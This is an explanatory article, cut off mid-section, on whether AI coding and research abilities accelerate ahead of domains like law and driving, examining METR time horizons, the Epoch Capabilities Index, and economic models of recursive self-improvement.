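# Whether AI research-relevant capabilities accelerate ahead of other AI capability domains

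## What is being compared, and on what scales

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more to further development. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the idea in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. This was speculation for decades, but by 2026 AI companies were giving their own systems a large part of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code.

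Researchers disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up AI progress. The overall pace of progress cannot settle this, because companies also buy more computing hardware every year and keep finding new training methods. The order in which abilities improve may be more informative. Better coding helps directly to build the next AI, whereas better contract drafting helps only indirectly, by bringing in money. So if AI is speeding up AI research, scores in coding and research might start rising faster before scores in law, driving or computer use (operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard) do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in an economic model. It separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy, and in its model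 the narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones do not.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers run them on frontier models, the most capable models available at the time. Since late 2024, the leading models have mostly been reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits tasks that a computer can grade. That is why it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America relayed in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

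### Which abilities count as research-relevant

Research-relevant capabilities are the abilities used to build better AI. Chan and colleagues divide this work into four stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them; designing experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets; running the experiments, which can involve spreading one job over many machines and watching for failures; and analysing the results. Coding and machine-learning engineering (the practical work of training and tuning models) clearly belong here. So does judgement about what to try next, but it is much harder to test. Most existing benchmarks cover software engineering instead, so a rise in "research" scores mostly reflects improvement in that one part of research.

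Three neighbouring fields are harder to classify. General software work uses the same skills as AI engineering, but tasks such as repairing a shop's checkout page do not advance AI. Cybersecurity requires close reading of code, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes security tasks alongside software and machine learning tasks in its best-known measure. However, training a better model does not require breaking into servers. Mathematics supplies some of the theory behind new algorithms, but much AI research relies on experiments rather than proofs.

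In mathematics and cybersecurity, as in coding, a computer can often check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp division between narrow and broad capabilities "a strong simplification", and think it plausible that a narrow acceleration would include easier-to-check tasks generally, including many parts of mathematics and all kinds of coding. Mathematics and cybersecurity therefore provide limited evidence on the question. If they speed up together with coding, the pattern would fit an acceleration in abilities that help build AI about as well as one in abilities that are easy to train. Law, driving and computer use are better comparisons because skill in them does little for AI research.

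### Three meanings of "ahead"

"Coding is ahead" can mean that AI is more capable at coding than at other things (a higher level), that it is improving faster at coding (a higher rate), or that its progress sped up earlier in coding (an earlier break, where a break is the date at which a trend becomes steeper or flatter). A different domain can be ahead in each sense. The following table uses invented figures, with level measured by the length of task an AI can complete and rate by the time this length takes to double.

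| Domain | Level at the end of 2026 | Doubling time now | Earlier doubling time | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 hours | 5 months | 7 months | January 2026 |
| Law | 1 hour | 3 months | 3 months | none |
| Computer use | 10 minutes | 6 months | 12 months | January 2025 |

In this example, coding has the highest level, law is improving fastest, and computer use sped up a year before coding did. The claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development is about acceleration, so the breaks are the most relevant measure. Someone who looked only at levels might attribute coding's lead to recursive self-improvement, but that lead could be old and come from something else, such as the huge amount of code on the internet for models to learn from.

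### Why percentage points mislead

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. A weak model fails nearly everything, a strong one passes nearly everything, and the score climbs steeply in between. The standard description is the logistic formula, which psychologists developed for educational tests under the name of item response theory:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

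C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the score rises with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

With a slope of 1, a model that starts level with the benchmark and gains one unit of capability raises its score from 50% to 73%. A model that starts three units above the benchmark and also gains one unit goes from 95% to 98%. The same improvement in capability adds 23 percentage points to the first model's score and three to the second's.

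The curve can also make steady progress look like acceleration. If capability rises by one unit a year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23, then shrinks back to 7. If a coding benchmark were in the steep middle of its curve and a law benchmark were still near the bottom, coding would appear to be pulling ahead even if both abilities were improving at the same rate.

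Slopes also differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a technical page from the institute behind one of the two main scales, compares two tests of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 points on Epoch's capability scale to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The distance is always 2.77 divided by the slope. The difference comes from the choice of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* (2026) explains that a thousand questions of roughly equal difficulty separate models very finely, but only within a narrow band of ability, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider band less precisely.

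A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the leading models once it is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's apparent maximum. If the scores are clustered well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. The paper compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a test of that size, and finds that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

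Usable benchmarks run out soonest in the domain where models are strongest, so a real acceleration there may look like a plateau. This biases the apparent order of gains against the strongest domain. Researchers use two scales for long-run trends, and both are attempts to avoid this bias.

### Time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI in units of human working time. The team at METR gathered 170 tasks: 66 single steps of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks that take a minute to about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and each task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Each AI model tried each task about eight times.

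The last step was to fit a logistic curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the model's slope, and h is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The same curve also gives horizons for higher success rates. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of h when β is 1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

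A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average over such tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

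The time-horizon scale is useful for comparing domains because tasks in law and driving, like those in coding, can be measured by how long they take a human. METR has estimated horizons for several fields on that basis. Its headline figure, however, comes from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. That figure already measures research-relevant and closely related abilities, so a steeper trend in it is not evidence about whether other domains steepened later.

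Estimates of individual horizons are also imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9 when METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell despite the strictly better performance because removing the stray failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. Estimates of the growth rate are more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for error in the human times, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

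Doublings of the time horizon may still represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If the same held outside software, a domain where AI lags would seem to speed up just because its time horizon was passing through the range of a few minutes. This remains a suspicion because Fithian's tasks are software tasks.

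The scale also had an upper limit. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported that research-relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

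The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model, which Epoch AI estimates from the model's results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They used the logistic formula given above and found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced all the scores. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as each shares benchmarks with other models that link the two. When an old benchmark saturates, measurement can continue on newer ones.

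The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is untrue. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A comparison between domains has to detect such differences, but a general index averages them out.

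Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In *Domain-specific ECI*, however, Epoch warns against using them to compare long-term progress, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices would still show a sudden jump in one domain, but not that a domain had been improving faster than the others for years.

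Time horizon and the ECI are more closely related than their graphs suggest. Both rest on a logistic curve. For time horizon, testers measure a task's difficulty directly, as the logarithm of human time, whereas for the ECI, difficulty is inferred from the fit. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, and Epoch AI estimated at the index's launch that 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of time horizon. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in hours therefore show much the same trend on different axes.

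### Do the units mean anything?

According to Epoch, the ECI is linear, so a step from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that talk of speed and acceleration presupposes a scale with equal units, such as degrees Celsius for temperature. He argues that no existing measure of AI has such units, including the ECI. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but is not 50% better.

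In his view, the logistic formula does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the units are equal. It treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 95% to 98% on any benchmark with a slope of 1, and it gives every benchmark a curve of the same basic shape. If the shapes may differ, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Measuring progress directly in hours works no better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on that scale a single version update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

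Lewis's most damaging point is that changes in the tests could have produced the speed-up that both scales show in 2024, so the two may not be independent confirmations of faster progress. Benchmark designers responded to reasoning models with many new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. METR's suite also switches from tasks of a few seconds to longer ones, and its trend steepens at about the point where models reach the longer tasks. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes and the index may have allowed for that correctly.

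Some comparisons are still valid despite these problems. Lewis accepts that a higher score is good evidence of a better model, and that people can roughly rank gaps even when they cannot measure their size. So it can be sound to say that AI is "much further ahead in coding than in computer use", but not that it is "three times further ahead". Comparing rates across domains requires the further assumption that a doubling in law represents as much progress as a doubling in coding.

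The dates of sharp breaks in progress can be compared across domains, such as coding and law, even if the domains share no unit. If progress on some scale abruptly doubles its pace in June, then after any smooth rescaling, such as converting ECI points into hours, the trend line still has a corner in June, and its slope just after the corner is still twice its slope just before. The timing of a gradual speed-up is harder to compare because a suitable choice of scale can turn the curve into a straight line. In practice, a handful of frontier models a year may not be enough to distinguish a sharp break from a gradual speed-up.

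Changing tests can still create a false bend in the trend, but it would appear at a particular level of difficulty rather than on a particular date. Models of very different strength, such as the best American models and open Chinese ones some months behind them, would reach it at different times. It would not appear on a single unchanged benchmark where scores are still mid-range.

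## What a feedback loop, a spending surge and a new training method each predict

In recursive self-improvement, better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. People who expect this feedback loop often expect research abilities to improve first. But the loop might speed up every domain together, and research abilities could improve first even without it.

### Why many expect research to come first

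The best-known early version of the argument, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), did not include this order of gains. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so AI is already superhuman at all intellectual work when his loop begins. The question of which abilities improve first arises only for weaker machines, which are good at some things and bad at others.

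Tom Davidson modelled such machines in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily automate. He assumed that research and development (R&D) on AI software and hardware would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so when AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already do 40% of those in AI R&D. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson guesses that automating 40% of AI R&D tasks would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.8, and automating 20% by about 1.3.

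Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI, including plentiful training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes that do little harm. Much coding has these features. He also expects AI companies to have a strong incentive to use AI internally, and regulators to interfere less with that use than with use elsewhere.

His forecasts show why the level of AI capability should be distinguished from its rate of growth. His median guess was that AI would take five years to go from being able to do 20% of the tasks in AI R&D to all of them, but only three years to cover the same range in the economy as a whole. Research starts earlier, so it leads in level, but the wider economy moves through the range faster because AI is already speeding up progress by then. Both shares depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied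 by the quality of the algorithms, so better algorithms raise both.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, puts dates on the expectation. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and a vastly superhuman one in November. By December it has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

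*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. It argues that AI will automate coding first, because examples of code are abundant and a computer can test whether code works. A superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that algorithmic progress would be only about five times faster, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

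Part of their sequence follows from the definitions. Coding is part of AI research, so a superhuman AI researcher cannot arrive before a superhuman coder. Similarly, an AI that excels at every cognitive task cannot arrive before one that excels at research. Their forecast is about the length of the gaps between these milestones. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and they expected general capabilities to keep improving throughout. They stressed that the forecast relied heavily on intuition, and they replaced the model in December 2025.

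In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argued from benchmarks that there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. On the software-repair test SWE-Bench, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On an Anthropic test in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model, the average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Clark thinks that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling systems up and fixing whatever breaks. That same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up its own development.

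Clark's evidence comes almost entirely from coding, AI research and mathematics. It shows rapid progress in those areas, but concluding that they are ahead of other fields would require the same kind of evidence from areas such as law or driving. Clark also expects the gains to spread beyond research, and takes the same evidence as a sign that AI will increasingly be able to run businesses.

### The case for ordinary work first

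*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the common story as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett rejected that order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research.

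Their main reason is that research requires many different abilities. They looked at 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, only one qualified. The others involve handling samples, using equipment, working with other people or managing long projects, and an AI that could do all this could do most other jobs too. They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or advanced computer use.

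This argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. A feedback loop also does not require full automation, since an AI that wrote all the code but never chose an experiment would still speed up research.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about bottlenecks applies more directly to AI research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in AI both the computing power for experiments and the efficiency of algorithms have been growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that progress depends on experiments as well as on thinking. If AI labour can replace experiments only as well as machines replace workers in American manufacturing, a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips would stall before making algorithms ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of how well AI labour can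 replace experiments in AI research, and they do not rule out that a loop could work there.

They also estimate that R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. AI companies should therefore earn more by automating ordinary office work than by automating science. If the companies follow that incentive, they will train their models for skills such as computer use, and progress on those skills might accelerate first.

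Most of this concerns where AI will be useful, but its abilities could improve in a different order. Coding ability could accelerate years before legal ability, even if legal work still brought in more money. The two sides' main disagreement about the order of gains is whether AI can speed up research before it has the abilities needed for most other jobs.

### When a loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues make the disagreement more precise with a model built around algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. By one measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

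The basic model has three quantities:

- s is the percentage by which yearly improvements grow when efficiency is already 1% higher, leaving aside any help from AI. It is low if ideas get harder to find.
- r is the percentage by which yearly improvements grow when AI is 1% more capable at research.
- p₁ is the percentage by which AI's research ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The general name for such a number is passthrough.

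The loop runs from efficiency to research ability and from there to further improvements, so its strength is r × p₁. Progress accelerates by itself when:

s + r × p₁ > 1

The threshold is 1 because efficiency's growth rate is its yearly improvement divided by its existing level. Suppose efficiency rises by 10%. If s is 0.4, r is 0.5 and p₁ is 1, the sum is 0.9 and yearly improvements rise by about 9%. That is less than the 10% rise in efficiency, so the growth rate drops by about 1%. If r is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.2, yearly improvements rise by about 12%, and the growth rate rises by about 2%. It would keep rising for as long as these numbers held, even if nobody added researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the present loop below the threshold but getting stronger.

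A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding researchers. The model implies that, if human effort grows steadily and training compute stays fixed, the growth rate of efficiency settles at h / (1 − total), where total is s + r × p₁ and h is the contribution of the growing effort. If h is 0.55 and the total is 0.5, efficiency grows by 1.10 log units a year, which roughly triples it (e^1.10 ≈ 3). Raising the total to 0.75, which is still below the threshold, doubles the growth rate to 2.20 log units a year, or about ninefold annual growth.

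Growth would also change gradually. If the total jumped from 0.5 to 0.75 overnight, growth would rise from 1.10 to about 1.40 after one year and 1.65 after two. A feedback loop may therefore produce no sharp bend in the data that anyone could date.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a model that includes the time needed to develop each new system. A "reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics, gives the factor by which the loop strengthens or weakens a small gain:

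reproduction number = (research gain from better AI × share of it that survives development) / rate at which research gets harder

Gains compound from one generation of AI to the next when the number exceeds 1. More spending makes progress faster but, in the simplest version of the model, does not change this number. So a company can progress quickly with a weak loop, or have a loop above the threshold that is too slow to notice. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. The order in which domains speed up might be better evidence, but only if a loop affects domains differently.

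### When research accelerates alone

Cunningham and colleagues introduce such a difference by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. Algorithmic efficiency raises both, but only narrow capability helps produce the next round of algorithms. The condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate is therefore the same, except that p₁ is now the passthrough to narrow capability.

Let p₂ be the passthrough to broad capability, so that broad capability grows at p₂ times the growth rate of efficiency. If p₂ is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. If p₂ falls as efficiency rises, the fall offsets some or all of the acceleration. The condition for broad capability therefore has an extra term:

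s + r × p₁ + q > 1

Here q, which the paper calls a superelasticity, is the percentage change in p₂ for each 1% rise in efficiency. In the example where the first two terms sum to 1.2, a q of −0.1 brings the total to 1.1, and broad capability still accelerates. A q of −0.3 brings it to 0.9, and broad capability slows down while algorithms and research ability accelerate.

The condition does not depend on the size of p₂. If better algorithms help law only a little, legal ability will rise slowly, but its growth can still speed up when algorithmic progress does. AI research ability accelerates alone only if the benefit to other domains shrinks as algorithms improve.

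Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI research capabilities might pull ahead because other practical work is held back by a shortage of data. Better algorithms and more computing power could be enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, and computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. An AI that learns from millions of automatically graded programs could keep gaining from better algorithms, but one that learns law might run out of good examples.

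The evidence points the other way, though weakly. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms act like extra compute, the passthrough to general capability has been roughly constant. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess for its rate of change is close to zero. But in a general index, a rising passthrough in mathematics could offset a falling one in law. Better algorithms also may not act exactly like extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found algorithmic progress in the early, main phase of training was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

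### Why an acceleration may be brief

AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops once the parts AI cannot improve become the bottleneck.

Suppose training has two necessary steps, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to $50.5 million. This hundredfold improvement in one step has not quite doubled overall efficiency, which can't double unless the other step also improves. In the paper's terms, the passthrough from the improved step to overall efficiency falls towards zero.

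Some components can also improve only so far. Kernels are the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, and one that already uses half of the chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Clark says kernel design suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily check the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to verify, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. So the tasks that AI speeds up first might be a poor indication of how long the speed-up will last.

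Faster growth in general efficiency would still improve every domain for a while. Research alone would pull ahead if AI were also better at finding algorithms that mainly improve narrow abilities, such as new ways to train on automatically graded code. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible, but they have not yet combined the two parts of their model to work it out. The gap also might not last, because a narrow system tasked with raising benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in law and medicine too.

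### What happens to the other domains

In a feedback loop, AI research ability produces better ways to train AI, and companies generally use them to train a model that serves programmers, lawyers and everyone else. If the new algorithms are general, tests of that model will show gains in many domains. The usual inference from a feedback loop, that research capabilities will accelerate first, does not account for this.

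A simplified example shows what has to happen for research alone to speed up. Growth in algorithmic efficiency suddenly doubles from 1.10 to 2.20 log units a year, while compute stays constant. The passthrough is 1 for research and starts at 0.4 for law.

| Domain | Passthrough before | Growth before | Passthrough after | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Law, constant passthrough | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
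| Law, falling passthrough | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

With constant passthroughs, research and law both double their pace on the same date. Research improves faster than law before and after that date, but it does not speed up first. Law keeps its old pace of 0.44 a year only if its passthrough falls to 0.2, which cancels the faster progress in algorithms. If the passthrough fell to 0.3, law would improve by 0.66 a year, 50% faster than before, while research doubled its pace.

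Even with constant passthroughs, research might appear to be the only domain that sped up. Its growth rises by 1.10 log units a year, while growth in law rises by only 0.44. If measurement error hides changes smaller than about half a unit, the break in research will be detectable but the simultaneous break in law will not. The gap between the two domains also grows twice as fast after the change as before, which could be mistaken for a new advantage for research. Comparing proportional changes in pace avoids that mistake, but only more precise data can reveal the break in law.

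Law could also lag because a company might apply a new algorithm first to coding, where it already has millions of automatically graded tasks, and then need a year to collect good legal ones. But this delay would follow any training improvement that depends on graded tasks, whether AI or people discovered it.

A feedback loop that improves AI in general would speed up research-relevant and other capabilities at the same time, so a simultaneous speed-up is not evidence against a feedback loop. An earlier speed-up in research-relevant capabilities would be evidence for a narrow loop and against the simplest general one, unless something else explained it.

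### Spending and new methods

More spending on computing hardware should also speed up many domains at once. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so tripling either one has the same effect. On that assumption, a spending surge and a general feedback loop would produce the same order of gains.

The two effects might also be about the same size. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give roughly an elevenfold yearly rise in effective compute, or 2.42 natural log units, of which algorithms contribute 1.10 and investment 0.92. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore steepen the overall trend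 by 45%, and doubling the pace of investment growth by 38%, a difference that would be hard to detect in benchmark trends.

A spending surge, however, should end in a slowdown. In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run then triples every year, but soon reaches a limit. In a simple version of the model, in which AI does not help with research, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and then only about 2.5-fold. A surge would thus cause an upward break in the trend in every domain and later a downward one, and evidence of the cause should appear in company accounts and chip purchases.

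Spending can also be part of a feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. In this loop, broad capability contributes to further progress because customers pay for legal and office work as well as code. AI's commercial success could therefore speed up its progress at ordinary work even if AI did no research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to act more slowly than the loop through research, and note that AI companies still depend mostly on investors.

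A new training method should improve performance most on the tasks it suits. Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, for example, should improve coding, mathematics and parts of cybersecurity before it improves contract drafting. Progress should speed up with the first models that use the method, then at other companies as they adopt it, even if their own AI is too weak to help much with research. It should slow again once developers have exhausted the method, though new graded tasks could extend the gains.

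Cunningham and colleagues count a new training method as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. It is part of a feedback loop if AI helped to find it, and ordinary progress otherwise. The two cases may look identical on a graph of benchmark scores, so telling them apart requires knowing how the method was found.

### The predictions compared

Developers may also deliberately train AI for research. The following table adds this to the other explanations, and separates a feedback loop that improves AI in general from one that improves mainly narrow abilities.

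| Explanation | Which domains bend | When | At which companies | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feedback loop | All of them, in proportion to their earlier pace | Gradually, after companies use AI in research and train new models with the results | Those with the best internal AI, then others as ideas spread | Until research gets too hard or computing power for experiments runs short |
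| Narrow feedback loop | Coding and AI research, probably with other easily checked tasks; law and driving later or not at all | Gradually, after companies use AI in research and train new models with the results | Those with the best internal AI, then others as ideas spread | Until the easy improvements run out, unless a discovery helps other domains too |
| Spending surge | All of them, in proportion to their earlier pace | When models trained on the extra hardware appear | Those that raise their spending | Until spending growth reaches its limit, followed by a slowdown |
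| New training method | The tasks that suit the method | With the first models that use it | The inventor, then every company that adopts it | Until developers exhaust the method |
| Deliberate targeting | The chosen tasks and close relatives; others may slow down | With the first models trained for those tasks, possibly before AI speeds up any research | Those that choose to target research | While the focus lasts and extra training still pays |

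Of the entries for feedback loops, those on companies are the least certain. Companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use each other's models. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can therefore have a self-amplifying loop that none of them has alone. Suppose two identical companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and gains passing from one to the other add 0.5. Each company's loop would die out alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. If gains spread this easily, weaker companies could speed up soon after the leader, much as they would after copying a new training method.

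The time a company needs to develop a new model also limits how soon a feedback loop can show effects. In Burtsev's model, if each generation of AI takes six months and multiplies a gain by 1.5, adding researchers or chips cannot make the gain grow faster than 1.5-fold every six months. If a domain speeds up in the same month that engineers first receive a capable coding assistant, the speedup came too early for that assistant to be the cause.

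Several of these causes may act at once. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling, new kinds of AI and recursive self-improvement as separate routes to more capable AI that could operate in parallel. For example, a company could spend more money on a new training method that its own AI helped develop. The rows of the table would then describe different parts of one speed-up.

### Targeting before there is a loop

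Deliberate targeting is especially hard to separate from a feedback loop, because developers may target research in order to start one. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, hoping to get ahead of its competitors and China. Its model Agent-1, which finishes training in late 2025, is good at many things and great at helping with AI research. The strategy begins to produce results only in early 2026, when OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.

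In this story, someone comparing domains at the end of 2025 would have found research ahead. If the training focus was recent, research might also have been the first domain to speed up. But AI would not yet have noticeably contributed to its own development. The company's belief in a future loop would have been enough to produce the pattern, even if the belief was wrong. Real companies have similar ambitions, and Clark points to OpenAI's stated goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026.

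Erdil and Barnett's argument about profit implies that companies should target ordinary office work rather than research, and a company might switch between the two as its finances change. Cunningham and colleagues' model does not yet include such choices, which economists study as directed technical change.

Targeting and a feedback loop have different effects on overall progress. Targeting alone redistributes effort, whereas a feedback loop raises the overall growth of algorithmic efficiency. If a company only moves training compute and staff from law to coding, progress should speed up in coding and slow down in law, without that overall growth rising. Skills that are hard to train directly, such as judging which experiment to try next, may also help distinguish the two explanations, because training on graded coding tasks should improve such judgement less than it improves coding.

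If targeting did start a general feedback loop, research would speed up first, and untargeted domains would follow at least one model generation later. Targeting alone would not explain that later rise, but a spending surge could, so anyone who found this sequence would still have to check whether the companies had bought more chips in the meantime.

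## METR's comparison of time horizons across domains

Telling these explanations apart requires measuring several domains on one scale. The main attempt is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which extended time-horizon measurements from software and research tasks to contest mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. The paper relied almost entirely on existing results, using nine benchmarks for which many leading models had public scores and METR could at least roughly estimate how long the tasks take people.

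### From benchmark scores to time horizons

METR added an allowance for lucky guesses to its original formula:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

As before, t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 for a question with four options and zero for most open questions. The slope β here applies to each doubling of task length, so a slope of 0.6 means each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

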